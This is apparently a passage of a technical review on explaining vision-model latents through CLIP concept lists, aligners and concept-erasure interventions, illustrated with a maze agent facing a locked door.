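Any test with phrases depends on the phrases chosen. Ranking a concept list puts one phrase at the top for every latent, even when none of the phrases describes the latent's content.

Suppose the maze agent faces a locked door, and the list consists of "an open door", "a key", "an empty corridor" and "a wall". The table gives invented concept scores and the probabilities they would produce at CLIP's temperature of 0.01.

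| Phrase | Concept score | Probability with four phrases | Probability with "a locked door" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a locked door" | 0.26 | not listed | 99.3% |
| "an open door" | 0.21 | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| "a key" | 0.17 | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| "an empty corridor" | 0.12 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| "a wall" | 0.10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With four phrases, "an open door" gets a probability of 98%, even though the opposite is true, because it is the closest available substitute for the missing phrase. The probabilities only compare the phrases on the list, so a high probability doesn't show that the list is adequate.

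A longer list is less likely to omit the right phrase, but its top score also tends to be higher by chance. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. A useful baseline for a top score is therefore the top score from an equally long list of unrelated phrases.

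The experiments in this section concern image classifiers or CLIP's own embeddings, and none of them involves an agent.

### How researchers build concept lists

The simplest source of concepts is a dataset's existing attribute labels, such as those for colours and body parts in RIVAL10. Researchers can check each score against the labels, but the list covers only what the dataset's makers thought to label. For an agent in a simulator, the equivalent would be a phrase for each state variable, such as whether the door is locked.

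In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) build a broader list, which they want to be independent of any particular task. They take the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large set of image-text pairs used to train text-image models. To avoid duplicates, they prune the list until no two concepts have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

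This pruning could delete a distinction that an agent needs. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report an average cosine of 0.69 between different concept vectors for one CLIP model. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore not extreme, and the cosine between "locked door" and "open door" might well be higher.

Language models can also generate the phrases. Researchers usually prompt them for the key features of a class, things commonly seen with it, and broader categories that contain it. Lists that GPT-3 produced this way range from 370 concepts for 200 bird species to 4,751 for ImageNet. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, pool 4,229 such descriptions so that a phrase generated for one class is available for all others. For example, "can be hung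 from a tree" was generated for the class "swing" but also applies to a monkey.

Using these lists assumes that a vision model relies on the features that a language model associates with the class name. Bhalla and colleagues found that their caption-based list worked considerably better than a list from a language model for reconstructing and classifying CLIP embeddings. Their list was also designed to be large and general, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the phrases' source.

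### TEXTER and lists built for one image

A list can also be specific to one image, as in TEXTER, the method introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025). TEXTER's aligner is the same kind of affine map to CLIP ViT-B/16 that Moayeri and colleagues use, and it is trained on 20% of ImageNet's training images. Each image's list, called a concept bank, has 130 phrases. GPT-3.5 proposes 100 from the name of the predicted class, and a vision-language model proposes the other 30 from the image and the class name.

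The earlier method, Text-To-Concept, maps the latent of a whole photograph, which tends to produce a description of whatever is prominent in it. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". TEXTER instead identifies the six units that contributed most to the predicted class and synthesises an image that activates them strongly. It passes this "concept image" through the classifier and the aligner, then selects the three phrases with the highest concept scores. For the cat photograph, one of them was "whisker spots".

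Yamauchi and colleagues compared both methods against random phrases from the same bank, using CLIP to measure how well each explanation matched an image. The table shows their results on ImageNet for three of the five classifiers they tested.

| Source model | Image used for comparison | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concept image | 0.2306 | 0.2309 | 0.2376 |
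| ResNet-50 | Original photograph | 0.3079 | 0.3174 | 0.3108 |
| Vision transformer | Concept image | 0.2262 | 0.2256 | 0.2315 |
| Vision transformer | Original photograph | 0.3080 | 0.3143 | 0.3113 |
| Self-supervised transformer (DINO) | Concept image | 0.2260 | 0.2243 | 0.2337 |
| Self-supervised transformer (DINO) | Original photograph | 0.3081 | 0.3184 | 0.3098 |

The ranking depends on the image used for comparison. TEXTER does best on concept images, but it generates those images itself and chooses its phrases to match them. Text-To-Concept does best on the original photographs. Random phrases come close to both methods, and on concept images they slightly outperform Text-To-Concept for both transformers. They score well because the list contains only phrases proposed for the predicted class and the scored text includes the class name, so most of an explanation's apparent quality comes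 from how the list was constructed.

Another test depends less on TEXTER's own images. A segmentation model locates the part of the photograph that each phrase describes, and the researchers insert those parts into a blank image while tracking the classifier's score for the predicted class. For ResNet-18, TEXTER scored 0.51 on the resulting measure, Text-To-Concept 0.48 and random phrases 0.47. TEXTER scored highest for all five classifiers, while Text-To-Concept did worse than random phrases for two. This is better evidence that TEXTER's phrases describe parts of the image that affect the prediction, but the test can't distinguish between phrases that describe the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

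Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that TEXTER cannot retrieve a concept missing from the bank. They suggest treating uniformly low similarities or unstable rankings as a warning that a concept may be missing. This would catch some omissions, but not the one in the door example, where a close substitute got a fairly high score.

The same problem affects comparisons between classifiers. For photographs of bee-eaters, TEXTER returned phrases about plumage for ResNet-50 and phrases such as "pair bonding behavior" for two transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the transformers use relations between the birds. But every phrase in the bank was about bee-eaters, so a phrase about pairs could rank first just because the others matched even less well.

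### SpLiCE and its residual

Ranking scores each phrase separately, so several near-synonyms can fill the top places. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, looks for a small set of concepts whose vectors add up to the image embedding. Let ũ be CLIP's image embedding after centring and rescaling to length 1, and let the columns of C be concept vectors treated in the same way. SpLiCE chooses non-negative weights w to minimise

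‖Cw − ũ‖² + 2λ Σ wⱼ

The penalty λ removes concepts that contribute little. If the list contained a single concept c, the solution would be w = c·ũ − λ, or zero if that is negative. With more concepts, each receives weight only for what the others leave unexplained. Bhalla and colleagues typically set λ between 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves 5 to 20 concepts per image. They exclude negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. Allowing negative weights slightly improved the reconstruction, but the resulting concepts often referred to things that were not in the image.

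SpLiCE can reveal associations that a list written for each class would probably omit. In ImageNet, it linked monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and an inspection found purple flowers in nearly half of the class's validation images. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". At least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

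To use SpLiCE with an aligner, one would replace ũ with the centred and rescaled mapped latent. The residual, r = ũ − Cw, is then the part of that vector that the weighted concepts do not reproduce. At the solution, no concept on the list has a dot product cⱼ·r above λ, and every concept with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly λ.

For example, suppose the embedding of a locked door is 0.8d + 0.6l, where d and l are perpendicular unit vectors for "door" and "locked". With λ = 0.2 and only "door" on the list, "door" gets a weight of 0.6 and the residual is 0.2d + 0.6l. If "locked" is added to the list, it gets a weight of 0.4 and the residual shrinks to 0.2d + 0.2l, which reduces its squared length from 0.40 to 0.08. The penalty causes all of the remaining residual, so it is better to refit the selected weights without a penalty before interpreting a residual.

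In practice the residuals are large. Bhalla and colleagues found that combinations of their 15,000 concepts were often no closer to the original embeddings than combinations of 15,000 random vectors, although the reconstructions from real concepts were much better for classification. They conclude that the residual mostly reflects "non-semantic" properties of the image, such as camera position and lighting. This is probably only part of the explanation. Adding the ImageNet class names to the list raised accuracy significantly, so the residuals had also contained meaningful content that the original list had no name for. Many of those classes are species or breeds, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot identify.

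How much information SpLiCE preserves also varies. Ozdemir and colleagues ran it with its default settings on a different CLIP model. Accuracy was 37% on most classes of a 100-class ImageNet subset, compared with 68% for CLIP itself, and 10% on most of the 200 bird species, compared with 47%. The settings may not have suited this model, but a large loss on birds is consistent with the shortage of species names.

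A residual may contain a missing concept, a camera angle or a mismatch between image and text directions, and its size is not enough to tell which. One could instead train a classifier on the residuals to distinguish locked doors from open ones. If it succeeded on new frames, the selected concepts would not have fully captured the distinction. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the aligner may already have mapped the distinction to zero, removing it from both the concept weights and the residual.

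### Random words and replaced lists

A method that uses a concept list can work well even if the words' meanings contribute nothing. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance* for a popular way of improving CLIP's classification, which averages the scores of several descriptions of each class written by GPT-3, such as "waffle, which has a round shape". They kept the class name but replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters.

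| Text used for each class | Average accuracy on eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Class name in a standard sentence | 57.34 |
| With GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56 |
| With random words and characters | 58.57 |
| With GPT-3 descriptions of a different class | 55.03 |
| With a broad category, such as "food" | 58.96 |

The random text worked as well as the descriptions, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many versions of the same class name. Concept vectors are also averages over phrasings, so an improvement from averaging does not show that the added wording contributed any meaning.

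The words do affect CLIP's performance, though, since descriptions of the wrong class reduced average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 43% to 34%, while accuracy on birds and pets hardly changed. Broad categories helped most where class names were vague or ambiguous, such as "boxer" in a collection of pets. But birds were slightly easier to classify with the wrong categories "land use" or "food" than with "bird". Experiments should therefore include both a control with random words and one with meaningful but wrong words.

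These experiments kept the class name in every phrase. Concept bottleneck models do not, so a different argument applies to them. Their scores for an image embedding u are Cᵀu, apart from any rescaling. If the columns of C span the text-image space, the scores determine u exactly, so a linear classifier on the scores can do anything that a linear classifier on u can do, whatever the words are. Even 512 random vectors almost certainly span a 512-dimensional space. High accuracy from a bottleneck with thousands of concepts is therefore not evidence that the words matter, unless each class can use only a few concepts.

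This argument also complicates experiments on list size. Ozdemir and colleagues developed EZPC, which multiplies both the image embedding and the class-name embedding by a matrix A with one column aⱼ per concept. For an image embedding v and a class embedding t, the class score is

Σⱼ (v·aⱼ)(t·aⱼ)

so each concept contributes one term. Training starts with the concept vectors as columns and adjusts them to reproduce CLIP's predictions, with a penalty for moving them away from their starting points. With 250 randomly chosen concepts, the method agreed with CLIP's top prediction on 69% of images from the ImageNet subset. Agreement rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts and 93% with the full 4,751. The CLIP model in this experiment has 1,024 dimensions, so much of the gain up to 1,000 concepts could come from covering more dimensions. Repeating the experiment with random words at each size would separate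 this effect from the benefit of a richer vocabulary.

The columns also change considerably during training. Their average cosine with their own original concept vectors was 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the meanings survive, but the original vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.69 with one another. It would be more informative to test whether each trained column is still closer to its own phrase than to the other phrases. Some of the top-ranked concepts look doubtful. Those for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes". When training gave more weight to matching CLIP's predictions, accuracy rose but more unrelated concepts appeared.

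Ozdemir and colleagues also removed the ten concepts that contributed most to each prediction. This changed the predicted class for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. They interpret the difference as evidence of causal influence. It shows that the ranking identifies influential directions, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. The class score is a sum, so removing its ten largest terms would usually have more effect than removing ten random ones, even if the labels were meaningless.

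Replacing the whole list is a more demanding test. An ordinary bottleneck learns a separate set of class weights for every concept, so a new list requires new training. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network that takes a concept's text embedding and outputs its weight for each class. They limited the model to about 30 concepts per class on average. After training with GPT-3's concepts, they substituted lists that two newer language models had generated from the same prompts. The table shows accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the vision model.

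| Dataset | Training list (%) | DeepSeek-V3 list (%) | GPT-4o list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet | 80.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
| Places365, scenes | 51.4 | 37.2 | 35.7 |
| CUB, bird species | 80.5 | 23.1 | 28.7 |

Accuracy barely changed on ten broad classes but fell by more than 50 percentage points on bird species. Du and colleagues report that one pass of fine-tuning was enough to adapt the model to the new lists, which suggests that the lists contained enough information for the task. If so, weights learned with one wording do not transfer reliably to another wording with a similar meaning. Du and colleagues advise caution when using lists from language models for fine-grained categories.

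The distinctions that matter for an agent's actions are also fine-grained, so a finding about locked doors would be more credible if it still held after someone else rewrote the concept list.

### Directions found first and named later

One can also look for directions that the source model uses and then name them, rather than starting with words. This is usually done with a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes each latent using many more units than the latent has coordinates, with only a few active at once, and then reconstructs the latent from them. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one recognisable feature. TEXTER includes a version with eight times as many units as coordinates, in which 10% of the units can be active.

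When Yamauchi and colleagues generated concept images from a vision transformer's original units, the model assigned 11% of them to the class it had originally predicted, compared with 99% when they used units from the sparse autoencoder. For ResNet-50, the figure fell from 92% to 83%. The names still came from the 130-phrase bank, so using the autoencoder did not remove the bank's limits.

The discover-then-name method (Rao et al., 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features and names each unit with the vocabulary word whose text embedding is closest to the unit's direction. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this method with SpLiCE, which uses text embeddings as a fixed dictionary.

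SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) uses example images to represent units in the text-image space. It collects the images that most strongly activate a unit, embeds them with a model such as CLIP, and combines the embeddings into one vector. People can then search the units with text or label them from a set of candidate phrases. The method needs no aligner because CLIP embeds the example images directly.

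Finding units with a sparse autoencoder before naming them solves one problem with fixed lists, because a unit can be found even if the list has no suitable name for it. Suppose the list contains only "door", but one unit is active at locked doors and another at open ones. A researcher could notice the difference by looking at the frames that activate each unit. A sparse autoencoder can still miss a rare or faint distinction, because it is trained to reconstruct the latent accurately as a whole.

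The naming step has the same weaknesses as before. Sammani and Deligiannis divided the important regions of images into groups, such as snouts and ears, and matched each group to the closest phrase, but many groups received the same one. They corrected this with optimal transport, which spreads the phrases more evenly over the groups. More varied names are not necessarily more accurate. If the list has "a door" and "an open door" but no phrase for a locked one, the correction could give "an open door" to the unit for locked doors just to avoid a repetition. A captioner would not need a fixed list, but its output would also depend on which descriptions are common in its training data.

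In a simulator, one can directly check the name given to a unit by recording the state variables whenever the unit is active. For a unit named "locked door", for example, this shows whether the door was locked at those times.

### Negation, number and spatial relations

Concept lists mostly contain short, affirmative phrases, and CLIP is less reliable with more complex ones. Its embeddings combine concepts approximately by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank picture and approximating the combined picture's embedding with a weighted sum of the separate images' embeddings. The best weights were close to 0.5 each, and the sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the actual embedding. For two joined captions, the cosine similarity was 0.88.

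Some of this similarity comes from the direction that all of CLIP's image embeddings share. The average length that Restrepo and colleagues measured for everyday photographs implies an average cosine of about 0.48 between two unrelated images. A weighted sum of two image embeddings, with weights of about 0.32, would then have a cosine of about 0.56 with an unrelated third. The measured values are clearly higher, which gives the additive account some support, but it leaves out a substantial part of the embedding.

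To the extent that the account holds, it predicts three kinds of failure.

- Spatial relations: "a key to the left of a door" and "a door to the left of a key" have the same parts and would get nearly the same vector. In the test with joined captions, the first caption had a weight of 0.59 and the second 0.47, so order had some effect, but a greater weight on whatever comes first does not encode the relation "left of".
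- Number: averaging the vectors of two identical keys gives the vector of one key. This fits the weakness at counting that Radford and colleagues reported for the original CLIP.
- Negation: "a door that is not locked" contains "door" and "locked", so it could score highly on a frame with a locked door.

Reversing the sign of a concept vector is a poor substitute for negation. Bhalla and colleagues found that even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space, and the frames that score lowest for "a locked door" may contain no door. It is better to compare the scores for "a locked door" with those for an affirmative phrase such as "an open door".

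Averaging the vectors for two concepts does not express "and" either. Apart from rescaling, a frame's score against the averaged vector is the average of its scores for the two concepts. A frame that scores 0.30 for "a key" and 0.10 for "a locked door" ties with one that scores 0.20 for both. Scoring the two phrases separately, with a threshold for each, avoids this but still can't show which of two doors is locked. For that, a probe trained on the simulator's labels is a better choice.

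## Intervention tests of whether a model uses the concepts read from it

A high concept score shows that a mapped latent resembles a phrase, but it doesn't show that the source model's output depends on whatever produced the resemblance. Suppose the maze agent's latent clearly records whether the door is locked, but the policy gives that part of the latent a weight of zero. The aligner could then read the lock correctly on every frame, even though that information has no effect on the agent's moves.

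The direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to change that concept in the latent and see whether the output changes. Earlier studies only compared concept scores with the model's predictions. More recent work removes concepts from the latent and runs the rest of the model on the result. All of these experiments use image classifiers, so they offer methods for studying agents but no findings about them.

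### Whether concepts come in the expected order

If a classifier recognises trucks for sensible reasons, its latents for pictures of trucks should score higher for "metallic" than for "ears". *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) defines 522 such orderings for the ten classes of RIVAL10, using 18 of the dataset's labelled attributes. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it, and every relevant attribute should score above every irrelevant one. Trucks have 6 relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 orderings.

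The source model was a ResNet18 with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10. Its latents and the target CLIP model's embeddings both have 512 dimensions. The affine map reached an R² of 0.786 on test images, while many of Moayeri and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.6. RIVAL10 may be easier because much of the variation among its images is between ten quite distinct classes.

On pictures of trucks, most of the 72 orderings held at a high rate, with similar results for CLIP's own embeddings and for mapped latents. The exceptions mostly involved "text". The scores follow the content of the images and can't be explained overall by some concepts having a large bias that raises their scores on every image, because the expected order reverses between classes. For example, "metallic" should outscore "ears" for trucks but not for cats, and Mangal and colleagues report similar results across classes. However, an ordering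 could hold for every truck even if the classifier's last layer ignored both attributes.

### Proving an ordering with linear constraints

Mangal and colleagues also tried to prove that certain orderings hold whenever the model predicts a given class. The last layer of ResNet18 is linear, so it gives class k the score hₖ·z + βₖ and predicts the class with the highest score. To prove that "wheels" beats "ears" whenever the prediction is "truck", one searches for a counterexample, which is a latent z that meets three conditions:

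1. Every coordinate of z lies within a chosen range, lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
2. The model predicts "truck": h_truck·z + β_truck ≥ hₖ·z + βₖ for every other class k.
3. "Ears" beats "wheels": t_ears·(Wz + b) > t_wheels·(Wz + b), where both concept vectors have length 1.

The third condition can use dot products in place of cosines, since the length of the mapped latent doesn't affect the order. All the conditions are then linear in z, and an ordinary solver can check them in at most a few seconds. The calculation uses only the last layer and the aligner, not the image encoders. If the solver finds no solution, the ordering holds for every latent in the box that the ranges define.

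Mangal and colleagues set the ranges from the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the images classified as trucks. To allow for failures, they measured the largest possible violation of each ordering. Violations shrank when they used only correctly classified images, and shrank further when they split each class into ten or eleven smaller boxes. Some boxes had no violations, but each of those contained only one latent. When they applied the method to CLIP's own embeddings, the solver found a counterexample in every case, even with ranges of only a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the mean.

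These counterexamples are weak evidence against the models. Almost all points in a 512-dimensional box combine coordinate values in ways that no image would produce, even though each value is within its normal range. Mangal and colleagues suspect that many violations come from such points. A successful proof would also be weak evidence, because "wheels" might rank above "ears" everywhere in the box, whatever the model predicts. Finding a counterexample after dropping the second condition would rule this out. It would show that the ordering depends on the prediction within the box, but not that changing the concept changes the prediction.

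### Faithful alignment and the misread plane

The proofs concern scores that have passed through the aligner, so they are only as meaningful as the map. Mangal and colleagues define two spaces as faithfully aligned if there is a map r such that

r(f(x)) = g(x) for every image x

where f(x) is the source model's latent and g(x) is CLIP's embedding. Scores computed through the map would then be identical to scores computed from CLIP directly.

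The learned map does not meet this standard, as an R² below 1 already implies. Mangal and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 misclassifies as a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly, but CLIP's classifier also outputs "ship" when it receives the mapped ResNet18 latent instead. In another example, ResNet18 misclassifies a ship as a frog, and the mapped latent produces the same error. These examples show that the learned affine map is inexact, but they do not rule out another map that satisfies the definition. A lookup table would satisfy it for any model that gives every image a different latent.

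The failure on the plane is useful for interpretation. The mapped latent reproduced the classifier's mistake, so it contained information about ResNet18 that CLIP's own embedding lacked. If the alignment were faithful to CLIP, the mapped latent would always match CLIP's embedding of the image, and there would be little reason to use the aligner.

Mangal and colleagues describe a faithful alignment as one that loses no information, but this is true only of information in CLIP's embedding. In the earlier example where CLIP encodes only the type of room, the map is faithful by their definition because it predicts CLIP's embedding perfectly, yet it discards the information about the lock.

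### Locating an error in the encoder or the head

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used disagreements like the one over the plane to locate errors. Their ResNet18 and CLIP models were of the same kind, and their map had the same R². They divided the classifier into an encoder, which produces the latent, and a head (the last layer), which turns the latent into a class.

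The method uses CLIP as a reference, so it applies only to images that CLIP classifies correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute a mistake to the encoder if CLIP's classifier gives the wrong class for the mapped latent, because the latent was presumably already wrong. Otherwise they attribute it to the head, because the latent contained the information needed to classify the image. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. Of these 145 errors, the method attributed 61 (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head.

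They then altered every test image with an adversarial attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. ResNet18's accuracy fell to zero, and the method attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder. This is close to the expected result, because the head never receives the pixels and the attack can only work by changing the latent.

The figures for ordinary errors are harder to interpret. Apart from normalisation, the aligner and CLIP's classifier together form a second linear classifier on the same latents. A "head error" is an image that this second classifier gets right and ResNet18's own head gets wrong. Two linear classifiers will disagree on some borderline images even if neither is faulty. A useful baseline would be to train another head for ResNet18 in the ordinary way and count how many of the 145 errors it corrects.

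### How good the map has to be

Hu and colleagues assume that the map is of high quality. If it sometimes distorts a good latent, the method will wrongly attribute the map's error to the encoder. Their validation experiment gives an estimate of how often this happens. They randomised some weights in the head and left the encoder unchanged. The damaged model got 4,672 images wrong that CLIP got right. The method correctly attributed 4,571 of these errors to the head, but attributed the other 101 to the encoder.

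Only 61 images had counted as encoder errors before the damage, so the undamaged ResNet18 had classified at least 40 of the 101 correctly. Its original head could identify the right class from their latents, but CLIP's classifier could not after the mapping. Forty images is under 1% of the 4,672, so the map seems good enough for ordinary pictures in ten broad classes. It is probably less reliable on the difficult images that ResNet18 misclassifies, and some of the 61 encoder errors may have been caused by the map instead.

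The opposite mistake, attributing encoder faults to the head, looks more serious. When Hu and colleagues randomised weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder. But when they damaged only the third of the encoder's four residual blocks, the method attributed 72% of the errors to the intact head. The 58% figure for ordinary errors may therefore include some that the encoder caused.

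To find the concepts behind the errors, Hu and colleagues also compared how often one attribute outscored another on correctly classified and misclassified trucks, for every pair of attributes. The rates differed by an average of 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. They take this as confirmation that the latents are worse for encoder errors. However, there were only 8 trucks with encoder errors and 14 with head errors. If an ordering holds for 80% of trucks, random groups of these sizes would differ from that rate by about 0.12 and 0.09 on average, so chance could account for most of the pattern. The largest differences, of 0.25 to 0.45, mostly involved "wheels" and "text" and are more credible leads.

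### Detecting errors while the model runs

The same orderings can be used to monitor the model for faulty predictions. For each new image, Hu and colleagues record which concept of each pair scores higher. They compare this pattern with a typical pattern for correct predictions of the same class and a typical pattern for faulty ones, and flag the image if its pattern is closer to the faulty one. This requires only the aligner at run time, which takes much less compute than running CLIP. They summarise the accuracy as roughly 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications, but the detailed results vary widely. The first four rows of the table each show results for a different method of generating adversarial images.

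| Faulty inputs | Faulty inputs flagged (%) | Normal inputs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one large step | 74.0 | 94.3 |
| FAB, smallest change that works | 68.3 | 95.0 |
| PGD, many small steps | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| PGD with a limit on the total change | 9.7 | 91.7 |
| Mixture of the above | 63.1 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3 | 95.1 |

About 80% is a fair average for the three strongest attacks across faulty and normal inputs. The weak result for PGD with a limit on the total change matters less because ResNet18 still classified 96% of those images correctly.

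The monitor flagged only 16.3% of ordinary misclassifications overall, so the 80% figure is not a fair summary for them. The rates for individual classes, between 50% and 100%, are inconsistent with that total and are based on about 41 misclassified images across ten classes. At the overall rates, the monitor would catch about 7 of the 41 errors and raise about 59 false alarms on correctly classified images.

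### Erasing a concept and running the model

Unlike the studies so far, Canizales and colleagues change the latent. They map it into CLIP's space, erase one or more concepts there, map the result back to the source model's latent space, and run the head on it. If the predicted class changes, they conclude that the erased concepts had a causal role in the prediction.

Mapping from CLIP embeddings back to the source model's latents requires a second map. This can be the pseudoinverse of W, which reverses the aligner as exactly as possible, or a new regression from CLIP embeddings to latents. To compare the two, Canizales and colleagues trained a supervised probe for "wheels" on the source model's latents and applied it before and after the erasures, using images with wheels and no ears.

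| Return map | Original latent | After erasing "wheels" | After erasing "ears" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regression | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.93 | 10.61 | −0.16 |

With the pseudoinverse, erasing the wheels raised the probe's value more than tenfold, and erasing the ears removed the wheels. This is probably because the pseudoinverse magnifies every direction that the aligner W shrank. If W shrank a direction a hundredfold, an edit of size 0.1 along it becomes one of size 10. Canizales and colleagues therefore use the regression.

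The regression is stable, but it hardly erases anything in this example. Erasing the wheels lowered the probe's value by 0.13, but erasing ears, which weren't there, also lowered it by 0.07, so more than half of the drop isn't specific to wheels. The regression learned to predict whole latents from CLIP embeddings, and it can probably infer wheels from the concepts that remain, such as "metallic" or "rectangular".

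A further check separates the effects of the round trip and the erasure. The table gives the probe values for two source models.

| Source model and probe | Original latent | After round trip | After erasing "wings" | After erasing "horns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, "horns" | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ResNet18, "wings" | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| VGG19, "horns" | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
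| VGG19, "wings" | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The paper describes these images as showing wings but no horns, although the probe values suggest the opposite. For VGG19, an older convolutional network whose latents have 4,096 numbers, the round trip alone removed more than half of the "horns" value and introduced a "wings" value of 0.33. ResNet18 did better, but erasing "horns" still left about two thirds of the "horns" value that the round trip had preserved.

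Canizales and colleagues report that all their sanity checks hold. They count erasure as successful if the value falls at all. For the other checks, they report relative changes of up to 65% for CLIP and ResNet18, but they set no limit beforehand. The checks show that erasure usually pushes the latent in the intended direction, but not that it removes the concept.

### Three ways to erase

The results also depend on what it means to erase a concept in CLIP's space. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods. Their own, Ortho, finds the smallest change to the embedding that sets the dot products with the erased concepts to zero and leaves those with all other listed concepts unchanged. If u is the mapped latent, C has the concept vectors as columns and s contains the desired dot products, the edited vector is

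r = u − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀu − s)

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. If the concept vectors were all at right angles, this would simply subtract the embedding's component along each erased concept.

The second method uses SpLiCE's decomposition. It sets the weight of the erased concept to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the remaining concepts, so it also discards the residual. For VGG19, rebuilding the embedding often changed the prediction even before any concept was erased, and Canizales and colleagues dropped the method for that model.

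LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) uses examples labelled for whether the concept is present. It finds the smallest affine change that gives the embeddings zero covariance with the label, so no linear classifier can detect the concept. This is the strongest guarantee of the three methods, but the change must be recalculated for each new set of concepts.

### Minimal sets of concepts

A prediction may depend on several concepts together, so erasing them one at a time can miss the dependence. Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of minimal concept sets, meaning sets from which no concept can be dropped. A sufficient set preserves the prediction when they erase every other concept on the list. For example, "harbour" alone might be sufficient for the prediction "ship". A contrastive set changes the prediction when they erase it and keep the rest.

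A list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, which is too many to test individually. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original class, which lets them test a set with one run of the head. When they checked this by restoring up to ten random concepts to sufficient sets, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and class. Some of the reported sets are therefore sufficient only for the combination tested. They prove that the definition of minimal contrastive sets doesn't need the assumption. But two of their three search procedures shrink a set by removing one concept at a time, which can miss a smaller set if the assumption doesn't hold.

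They tested ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP itself on RIVAL10 and on EuroSAT's satellite images. The searches often found hundreds of sets per image, but a few sets were enough to summarise a class. In each of the four cases they analyse most closely, five or fewer sets covered every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did.

Some results make sense. When ResNet18 misclassified trucks, erasing "civic" changed the prediction for 75% of the images, "van" for 65% and "taxi" for 55%. When VGG19 mistook deer for cars, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the prediction every time. Others are strange. For CLIP, the most common sets included "fairy" and "coal" for fields of annual crops and a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships. Canizales and colleagues take irrelevant concepts as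 a sign that the model relies on spurious cues, but suggest that the map may be responsible for the many odd concepts with VGG19. The map is unlikely to explain "sausage", because CLIP's embeddings are already in CLIP's space and don't need to be mapped. It seems more likely that the erasure moved the embedding in a direction that the word doesn't describe well.

A sufficient set of concepts may also depend on information outside the concept list. In a 512-dimensional space, erasing all 300 concepts with Ortho leaves at least 212 dimensions untouched. "Taxi is sufficient" therefore means that "taxi" is sufficient together with whatever information remains in those dimensions. Canizales and colleagues exclude images whose prediction stays the same after the whole list is erased, so the remaining information is never enough by itself.

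### What an erasure shows when other concepts move

Concepts are correlated in real images, and any method for erasing a concept has to handle these correlations. In the earlier example of dungeons and kitchens, room and lock have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the latent now has a separate coordinate for each, and the head predicts "dungeon" if the room coordinate is above 0.5 and ignores the lock coordinate.

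To erase the lock, LEACE has to set the lock coordinate b to zero and also replace the room coordinate a with a − 0.8b, because otherwise the lock could still be predicted from the room coordinate. For a dungeon with a locked door, this lowers the room coordinate from 1 to 0.2, and the head stops predicting "dungeon". This happens for 90% of dungeons, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that the head uses the lock.

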